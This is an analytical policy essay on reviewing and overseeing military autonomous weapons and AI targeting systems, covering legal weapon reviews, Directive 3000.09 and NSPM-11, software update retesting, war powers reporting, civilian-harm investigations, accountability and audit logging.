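Lawyers review the weapon separately. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires legal advisers for commanders, a country that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews, and Directive 3000.09 also requires them for modifications.

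The lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether a treaty bans it, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use. A rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a civilian with it, because the soldier chooses the target.

Software in an autonomous weapon makes part of the choice of target, so the lawyers reviewing the weapon need to know how often the software is wrong, and where. A weapon that homes in on radars might be lawful far out at sea but not beside a civilian airport. The lawyers can approve it on condition that nobody uses it near airports, but the commander has to know that. Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which arguably includes software that proposes targets. The Pentagon's directive leaves such software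 out.

The treaty leaves each government to review its own weapons in secret, and only a minority of its more than 170 parties have said publicly that they have a standing review procedure. A review also depends on the evidence testers have collected. If nobody has tried the software on photographs of ambulances, even a careful lawyer can only point out that the test is missing.

### One version, in one place

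Reviewers approve a weapon as it was on the day of the test. Its error rate can change later even if nobody touches the software. Suppose a drone's software recognises 95% of rocket launchers but mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers:

| Place | Launchers | Trucks | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 20 | 80 | 19 | 0.8 | 4% |
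| Main road | 20 | 5,000 | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The software performs equally well on the test range and over the road, but over the road most of the "launchers" it reports are trucks. A commander would learn almost nothing about using the drone there from a review based on the test range.

The enemy adapts as well. A launcher crew that learns what the software looks for can hide those features or build wooden decoys. Engineers respond by retraining the model on new pictures, which can make it worse at something it used to do well. They may need to release an update every month, and each one may look too small to matter. If each update raises the number of false reports by 10%, an increase testers could easily miss, the number more than triples in a year.

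The directive requires a modified weapon to get both senior approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. This means comparing it with the approved version and not just with last month's, which is the right way to catch a gradual decline. The weak point is the word "substantially", because the armed service that wants the update has to submit it for approval and so, in practice, is the first to judge whether the change is large enough to need approval. The service can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

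### When to review again

Iterative assessment is the alternative to a single review. Testing continues for as long as the weapon is in service, and certain events reopen its approval. The directive already requires some of this. Testers must check that later software changes have not damaged important safety features, and the military service that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for more tests.

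| Event | What may have changed | What the 2023 directive requires | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model | Errors may appear on objects the old version recognised | New tests, plus new approval if the algorithms differ substantially | Repeat every earlier test and compare the results with the approved version |
| The weapon moves to a new theatre | Terrain, weather, civilian vehicles and the share of real targets | New approval if the earlier one does not cover the surroundings | Test it on recent local images before its first mission |
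| Commanders want to attack a new type of target | The risk to civilians and the political consequences | New approval if the earlier one does not cover the targets | Always return it to senior officials |
| The weapon hits the wrong target | The same fault may be present in every copy | No automatic new approval | Suspend the function involved until someone finds the cause |

Retesting after every event takes time and money, and many of the tests will reveal no fault. Retesting is most urgent after an incident. Eleven days after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, another Patriot shot down an American jet. A committee that meets every quarter would probably not have met between the two.

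Reviewers also need to know when a weapon has changed. Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to write or test software. A person must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules cover AI as a programming tool, but a weapon needs a similar record for the model it carries. Without one, an investigator may be unable to tell which version was in use when the weapon fired.

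### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they should hear of an update before the public does.

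The memorandum calls for changes without listing them. It tells officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously, but doesn't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. One provision should help reviewers by requiring the Pentagon to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could replace the reviewed model overnight.

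A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a country that hosts American forces, hoping that the host government would then close the bases. Tests of accuracy alone would miss this weakness, so testers would have to try to deceive the weapon. But a senator's letter can't force the Pentagon to answer or to delay an update.

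### Ten days for a legal review

The Pentagon has moved faster on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. In late September, Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to treat delay in approving them as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to the announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who refuse a request must give written reasons to the counter-drone task force. If officials have not decided after 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

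Some of this is sensible. The armed services no longer repeat a safety review of the same equipment, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. Repeating an identical review adds little. The lawyers' 10 days also start only when they have the information they need, so in principle they can insist on seeing test data first.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence under which a deputy general counsel would have helped coordinate a review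 before fielding.

The reporting rules encourage approval. An official who says no has to explain the decision to an organisation whose job is to get these weapons into use. Hegseth could balance this by requiring officials who approve a weapon to state what nobody has tested and who accepted that risk. This is more serious because many counter-drone weapons that protect a base would be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. For those weapons, the legal and safety reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are most of the review that remains.

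### What waiting costs

The case for speed is strong. Soldiers die when a working defence arrives late, as the corrected Patriot software did at Dhahran in 1991. A drone crew that changes tactics every few weeks can also make a weapon obsolete before a slow review ends.

A test is worth the delay if it would save more lives on average than the weapon would have saved in that time. Suppose a new defence would save one life a week, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that would eventually kill 50 people. Averaged over that chance, the fault would kill five people. A 13-week test that was certain to find it would prevent five deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 13. A two-week test that found the fault four times out of five would prevent four deaths on average, and the delay would lead to two.

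These numbers are invented, and different ones would justify a longer test. If the new weapon replaces one that works nearly as well, or if the country is at peace, waiting does almost no harm. The same is often true of a weapon meant for attack, which commanders can usually hold back. Urgency is therefore a good reason to shorten tests of a base's defences during drone attacks, but not tests of every autonomous weapon.

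People who have spent years on a weapon tend to test what they expect to work, so there is a case for independent testing. An outsider might have checked before the 2003 war whether friendly jets met Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and judges whether the ones it oversees meet them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half its staff.

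Independent testers may ask for more tests than the risk justifies, because they get the blame if a weapon they passed kills the wrong people, but seldom if soldiers die waiting for one. A deadline is a fair way to counter that bias if there are enough testers to meet it. With half the staff, a shorter deadline would probably lead to fewer tests.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed to put much of the directive into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would keep the reviews before development and before fielding. If it became law, a future deputy secretary could not weaken these requirements by signing a new directive.

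In other ways the bill is looser. Only the under secretary for research would have to verify a weapon, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before it is fielded. The research under secretary's main job is to promote new technology. The under secretary for policy, who is better placed to judge the political consequences, would lose the power to refuse approval. The bill also keeps the exemption for operator-supervised defences.

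Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. A weapon with monthly updates would go through about 36 versions in that time. The bill requires tests after changes, but senior officials might never see most of those versions. An expiry date is still an improvement, because approval under the directive does not expire.

Some weapons without continuous human monitoring could be exempt from all the bill's requirements. The Secretary of Defense would have to review such a weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify Congress. Any of the defence committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Elected politicians rarely have a veto before a weapon is fielded. Courts might strike down this veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a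 law.

A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such rules usually become law through the annual defence bill, but the fiscal 2027 bill seems to have been unfinished in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts in Congress about a planned command for autonomous warfare. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and could try again to pass the rules from a stronger position.

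### The UN conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026.

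The United States and Russia had already weakened the draft by securing the removal of a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before an attack, according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. They also had the requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" removed, both of which a weapon review could have tested.

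The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Accounts of the outcome mention no agreed rule on human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. National reviews will therefore be the main check on new autonomous weapons until at least 2028, and the countries most likely to field these weapons will be reviewing their own.

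### Annual review and monthly updates

The yearly review in NSPM-11 applies to the directive, not to each weapon. A year is a reasonable interval for the directive, because its definitions and exemptions don't need monthly changes and the armed services need time to learn them. More than ten years passed between the directive's 2012 and 2023 texts.

If a weapon got new software every month, a yearly review would examine one version in twelve and leave a fault undiscovered for six months on average. A full monthly review would not work either if each review took two months, because the next version would arrive before officials had finished reviewing the last.

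The Pentagon should match each review to the kind of change. Automatic tests can check every update overnight against all the cases the approved version passed. Independent testers could spend a week or two testing a retrained recognition model before any unit receives it. Senior officials would then have to decide only on new types of target, new theatres and reductions in human supervision, which happen less often and raise political questions.

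Each approval should specify the exact software version and the conditions it covers, and the weapon should not run any other version. If an update fails its tests, units can keep the old version. But the enemy may have learned to fool it, so the commander also needs the option of having a person approve each target.

A minister's office could still use a yearly review to check that changes to a weapon or its use are prompting new reviews when they should. It could pick a few weapons at random, compare the software units are running with the approved versions, and test that software on data from recent operations. An unapproved version, or a unit using a desert-tested drone over a city, would show that changes were reaching the field without a review.

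## Reports, investigations and punishment after the act

Officers who expect a review may act differently beforehand, even though the review can't change the act it examines. For example, a commander who knows that the minister's office may inspect the unit's software has a reason to keep to the approved version, even in a year with no inspection.

### Feaver's theory of monitoring and punishment

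Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian leaders as employers and the armed forces as employees who know more about the work. Civilians choose how closely to monitor officers. Officers then choose between "working", which means doing what the civilians want, and "shirking", which can mean anything from stalling to open defiance. Their choice depends partly on whether they expect civilians to detect and punish shirking.

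Monitoring has a price in staff, time and military goodwill. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, a summary of the theory, civilians monitor less intrusively when that price is high. They can make up for it with heavier penalties. Suppose a required second check of each target takes an hour, and a commander values the hour saved by skipping it at 1 point:

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Commander's better choice |
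|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Dismissal, 100 points | 2 | Do the check |
| 2% | Reprimand, 10 points | 0.2 | Skip it |
| 20% | Reprimand, 10 points | 2 | Do the check |

An inspector who catches one skipped check in fifty is enough to deter a commander who expects to lose the job if caught. But if superiors dismiss only a quarter of the commanders who are caught, the expected penalty in the first row falls to 0.5, and a commander again gains more than he risks by skipping the check.

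Civilians sometimes leave defiance unpunished. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals whose insubordination they consider clear. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur after MacArthur defied him during the Korean War, while President Clinton kept Colin Powell in his post after Powell helped defeat Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

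Officers also obey for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's model. That seems right, since most officers follow most rules when nobody is watching. These habits matter most in secret units, where rule-breaking is least likely to be detected.

Punishment can deter only what an officer chooses to do, and an officer who sincerely believes that a clinic is a barracks sees no violation to avoid. Suppose a careful officer approves 100 targets a month and gets one in 200 wrong, which is six honest mistakes a year. If each mistake has a 2% chance of being detected, the officer has about an 11% chance of being caught at least once that year. Dismissing people for such mistakes would teach other officers to hide theirs or avoid the job. Officers should be punished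 for skipping the check, which they can control, rather than for every bad result.

American civil aviation makes a similar distinction. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. This gives safety officials information that pilots would otherwise keep to themselves.

### What Congress and the Bundestag must hear

Legislators supervise the president and ministers much as ministers supervise officers. They learn of an operation after it starts, and their influence depends on what they can do next.

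| Rule | When the clock starts | Deadline | If legislators object |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution, report | Forces enter hostilities or face them imminently | 48 hours | No automatic effect |
| War Powers Resolution, limit | The report is filed or due, whichever is earlier | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw safely | The president must stop unless Congress has authorised the fighting |
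| Notice of a sensitive military operation | After the operation | 48 hours | No automatic effect |
| Notice of a sensitive cyber operation | After the operation | 48 hours | No automatic effect |
| Briefing on cyber operations | Each quarter | Quarterly | No automatic effect |
| German Parliamentary Participation Act, urgent cases | The deployment begins | Government must seek approval without delay | The deployment must end |

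A sensitive military operation is mainly one in which American forces kill or capture someone outside a declared theatre of active conflict. A cyber operation counts as sensitive if it targets a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting and carries a substantial risk, such as retaliation or unintended damage. Covert action follows separate rules. The quarterly briefing covers the operations, their legal authority and the readiness of the cyber forces.

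These duties depend on an operation having an end, after which someone can write a notice. When software blocks and pursues intruders all year, the operation has no obvious end. The software's settings can also matter more than any single response. Congress could require a notice whenever officials expand what the software may do and, on fixed dates, a count of the actions it has taken.

The notices are classified, so outsiders can't measure how well the Pentagon complies. Prompt notice can also omit the most important facts. The administration reported its first attack on an alleged drug boat, carried out on 2 September 2025, as the War Powers Resolution requires. The public learned only in late November, from The Washington Post, that a second strike had killed two survivors. Congress then used the annual defence act to withhold part of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's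 office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of the boat strikes.

That is a small penalty, but it is certain and does not require a court case. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's version of the next defence act uses the method again. It contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

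### The 60-day limit during the Iran war

The American attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump notified Congress on 2 March, within the 48 hours allowed by the War Powers Resolution. The resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional authorization therefore ended on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April.

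This claim was weak. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, notes that American forces were still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April to disable its engine. The limit also covers imminent fighting, and Trump was threatening to resume the attack. On 7 May American aircraft struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official told Axios that these strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

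In July the president notified Congress that military action had restarted, as CBS News reported in *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (2026). Under the administration's reading, a new 60-day period then began. A president could use this reading to fight for 59 days, pause and start again for as long as the money lasted. Trump told reporters in September that he avoided the word "war" because "you are supposed to get approval" for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls it a war, then a 'military conflict.'* (2026).

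Earlier presidents used similar arguments. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) traces the practice of restarting the clock to Ronald Reagan, whose administration treated ten months of clashes with Iran in 1987–88 as separate incidents. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. In November 2025 an official used the same reasoning for the boat strikes. Drones carried out most of those strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

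That last argument matters for autonomous weapons because, if hostilities require danger to American troops, a war fought by machines might never start the 60-day clock, however many people it killed. The history of the law suggests a broader meaning. Just Security quotes the House committee's report, which said "hostilities" covered even a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired". But the committee did not put this definition into the law. To prevent this, Congress could define hostilities to include attacks by uncrewed weapons, whether or not any American is at risk.

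Congress tried to stop the Iran war on 23 June, when the Senate voted 50–48 for a House resolution directing Trump to withdraw. It was the first time both chambers had given a president such a direction under the 1973 law, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Most lawyers think such resolutions cannot bind him because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on legislative vetoes. *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the White House said this resolution had "no significance". A binding resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump vetoed two such measures in his first term, on Yemen and Iran, and the Senate failed to override him, according to *US Congress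 passes symbolic Iran war rebuke to Trump* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The deadline changed some votes. Senator Susan Collins changed sides at the end of April because she considered the war unlawful after 60 days. Senator Thom Tillis did the same on 24 September, when the second 60 days had passed, but the measure failed by one vote, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. Senator John Curtis of Utah had written in April that he would not support military action beyond 60 days without approval, according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*, but he was not among the four Republicans who voted to advance the September measure.

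Anderson thinks the law still restrains presidents, because they adjust their operations to appear to comply. He points to two possible penalties. Courts usually avoid war powers cases but have left open the possibility of ruling when Congress as a whole clearly opposes the president. Congress can also attach conditions to money the president needs. This second threat is stronger in a long war, when the military eventually needs more money, than in a short one that existing budgets can pay for. Legislators also hesitate to refuse money to troops in combat, and some judges have treated such funding as approval of the war.

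Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. They had at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 Senate seats by Greenberg Traurig's count on 12 November. They can write budgets and hold hearings, but on that count they would need 35 more House votes and 12 more Senate votes to override a veto. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to bring back its investigations subcommittee and hold more public hearings.

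### Germany's approval after the start

Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 normally requires the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to approve an armed deployment abroad before it begins. The government can act first if danger is imminent, or if a public debate would endanger people it wants to rescue. Even then, it must inform the Bundestag appropriately before and during the deployment, and request approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must end the deployment. The Bundestag can also withdraw approval it has given.

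The urgent procedure suits evacuations. German soldiers began flying people out of Kabul on 16 August 2021. The Bundestag approved the mission on 25 August, the day before it ended, when a refusal could have changed little.

An even shorter mission can escape a vote. In February 2011 German military aircraft evacuated 132 people from the Libyan desert, and the government did not ask the Bundestag for approval. The Greens in the Bundestag challenged this in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2015 the court ruled that such missions need approval in principle, but that the government need not seek it after a mission has ended. The government must still inform the Bundestag promptly and in detail, and members can then criticise it.

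The German rule has two advantages over the American one. A refusal ends the deployment without the government's consent, and a parliamentary group can ask a court to settle what counts as a deployment. But the governing parties usually have a majority and rarely want to defeat their own ministers. The threat of refusal probably matters more when a government decides what to request than when parliament votes. The act governs whether troops go, so a member of parliament could not use it to stop one strike during an approved mission.

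### Investigations of civilian harm

The American military normally investigates itself. After someone reports that a strike has hurt civilians, the command first assesses whether the report is credible. A commander may then appoint an officer to conduct a full investigation. That officer can question soldiers and order them to produce records, although they may refuse to incriminate themselves. The officer can't compel Iraqi or Iranian witnesses to speak and often can't reach the site of the strike.

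Outside investigators also face limits. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, but the defence secretary can halt an inquiry that touches sensitive operations and must then give Congress the reasons. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas but may then spend months negotiating over secret material. An international commission needs the consent of the countries involved. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for one after an American aircraft destroyed its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but neither the American nor the Afghan government agreed.

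| Attack | Public findings after | Individual punishment | Change proposed or made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Under seven weeks | None | Showing altitude on the ship's large displays |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Nearly seven months | Administrative action against 16 people, no criminal charges | Loading lists of protected sites into aircraft before take-off |
| Car and family home in Kabul, 2021 | About two months | None | Having someone challenge the strike team's assumptions |

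The victims or the press made it hard to stay silent about each of these attacks. The Pentagon at first defended the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It admitted the mistake a week after a New York Times investigation. Less visible cases are handled differently. In an analysis published in December 2021, the same newspaper reviewed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria and found no disciplinary action in any of them. In a 2020 study, Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict examined 228 fuller American investigations and found that investigators had visited the site in about 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in about 22%.

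Findings can also come too late to affect a war. The Dutch report on Hawija came almost ten years after the bombing, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school seven months after the strike. Correcting a database should not wait for a decision on whom to blame. One team could look for the fault and issue a correction within days, while another took longer to interview witnesses and establish who had broken a rule.

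The Kabul strike contributed to the Pentagon's 2022 programme for preventing civilian harm, which also introduced a common method of investigation. Staff cuts in 2025 undid much of that work.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

A threat of dismissal has no effect on targeting software. Engineers can correct or retrain it, but punishment can deter only if it applies to the people who built, approved or used the system.

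Some philosophers doubt that punishment after the act can always be fair. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, that the commander did not control the choice, and that the machine can't be punished in any meaningful way. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is unethical if nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death it causes.

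Commanders already answer for subordinates whose actions they can't fully predict. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under their control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A commander who ignores a weapon's known faults seems to deserve similar treatment.

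But this doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a program with no intentions can't commit one. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal, which is hard if the commander was careless rather than malicious. The reply works better outside criminal law, because a military can dismiss a careless commander and a state can pay compensation without proving anyone's intent. The gap in criminal law is also older than AI, since nobody went to prison for the strikes in Kunduz or Kabul.

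A larger practical danger is blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An analyst with 20 seconds for each target is an easy person to punish, though someone else set that pace. Responsibility should follow the decision each person controlled:

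| Person | Conduct to punish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ignoring a clear warning when there was time to act | What the screen showed, and for how long |
| Commander | Using the system outside its approved conditions, or setting an impossible pace | Orders, settings and workload |
| Approving official | Fielding it without the required tests | Test results and the signed approval |
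| Supplier | Hiding a known fault or changing the model without permission | Company test data and version records |

In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by a design fault in military equipment generally can't sue the contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. The last condition gives contractors a reason to report faults. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to a model whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely. The Pentagon could avoid this uncertainty if its contracts penalised contractors for failing to disclose faults or changes.

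### What a useful log contains

AI systems could leave better records than a human staff does. Few records were kept of President Johnson's early Tuesday lunches, whereas investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown could use the ship's data tapes to correct the crew's mistaken memory that the airliner was diving.

For a targeting system, investigators would need the model's version and settings, the data it used and the date of each item. They would also need every proposal, including rejected ones, with the score the software gave it. The log should show what appeared on the reviewer's screen, which files the reviewer opened, when they approved the target and who had last changed the limits. If a language model helped, the log should include the full questions and answers. After the strike, someone has to add what it actually hit, because otherwise the log won't show which decisions were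 mistakes.

Target files are rarely too large to store. At 340 targets a day, and assuming 100 megabytes of images and records for each, a day's log would fill 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping logs from drones is harder, because one that explodes on its target destroys its own log, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy first.

Even a complete log won't fully explain a decision. It can show that a model gave a building a score of 0.93, but not always why. A language model can give a reason when asked, but that reason may not match the calculation that produced its answer.

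The unit under review should not hold the only copy of the record, and a second could go to the inspector general within minutes. The system can also compute a short digital fingerprint of each entry and include it in the next, so that anyone who changed an old entry would have to change every later one to hide it. The Pentagon could send the latest fingerprint to Congress every hour. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the targets, but investigators could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the record. It would not prove that staff had entered everything or that the entries were true.

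Secrecy still limits who can read the logs. A log may identify an informant, show which Iranian radios American intelligence can hear, or contain data from an ally that forbids sharing it. Enemies could study it to learn how to fool the software, and suppliers will want to protect their models. These are good reasons to let only cleared staff read the logs, but they don't justify letting the armed forces alone decide which records an investigator sees.

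### Continuous access for overseers

In Norway and the Netherlands, independent committees can search the intelligence services' own systems without waiting for a report. Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces can visit any unit without notice and demand files from the defence ministry, which may refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. Soldiers can also complain to the commissioner directly, so the office combines scheduled inspection with the "fire alarms" that legislators prefer.

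A legislature could give a small cleared staff similar access to the logs of military AI. The staff would draw their own random samples and receive an automatic alert when, say, the share of approvals made in under a minute doubled, or commanders loosened a limit under NSPM-13, the president's delegation of cyber authority. Units could no longer choose which files the staff saw, and the staff might discover a bad habit in days instead of at the next quarterly briefing. In Feaver's terms, monitoring would take less effort and detection would be more likely, so smaller penalties would be enough to deter.

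Commanders will object that legislators would interfere in operations as Johnson did. Delaying legislators' access by a day, and giving them no power to stop a strike, would remove most of that temptation. The staff could still report a serious fault to the minister and the committee's leaders at once. A president may also claim that such access intrudes on the command of the armed forces. But reading a record is easier to defend than a legislative veto because it leaves the decision with the executive.

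The risk of leaks and intrusion is harder to dismiss, because a single system holding every target file would attract foreign spies. To reduce this risk, overseers could search the files at terminals inside the Pentagon that have no outside connection, instead of receiving copies.

Legislators may not want access to secret logs, because a member who could have seen a dangerous pattern and said nothing shares some of the blame, and voters seldom reward members for reading them. Most members did not follow domestic surveillance closely even when officials offered to brief them. Reviewing the logs therefore requires permanent staff with a duty to report, and the system should record which files they open.
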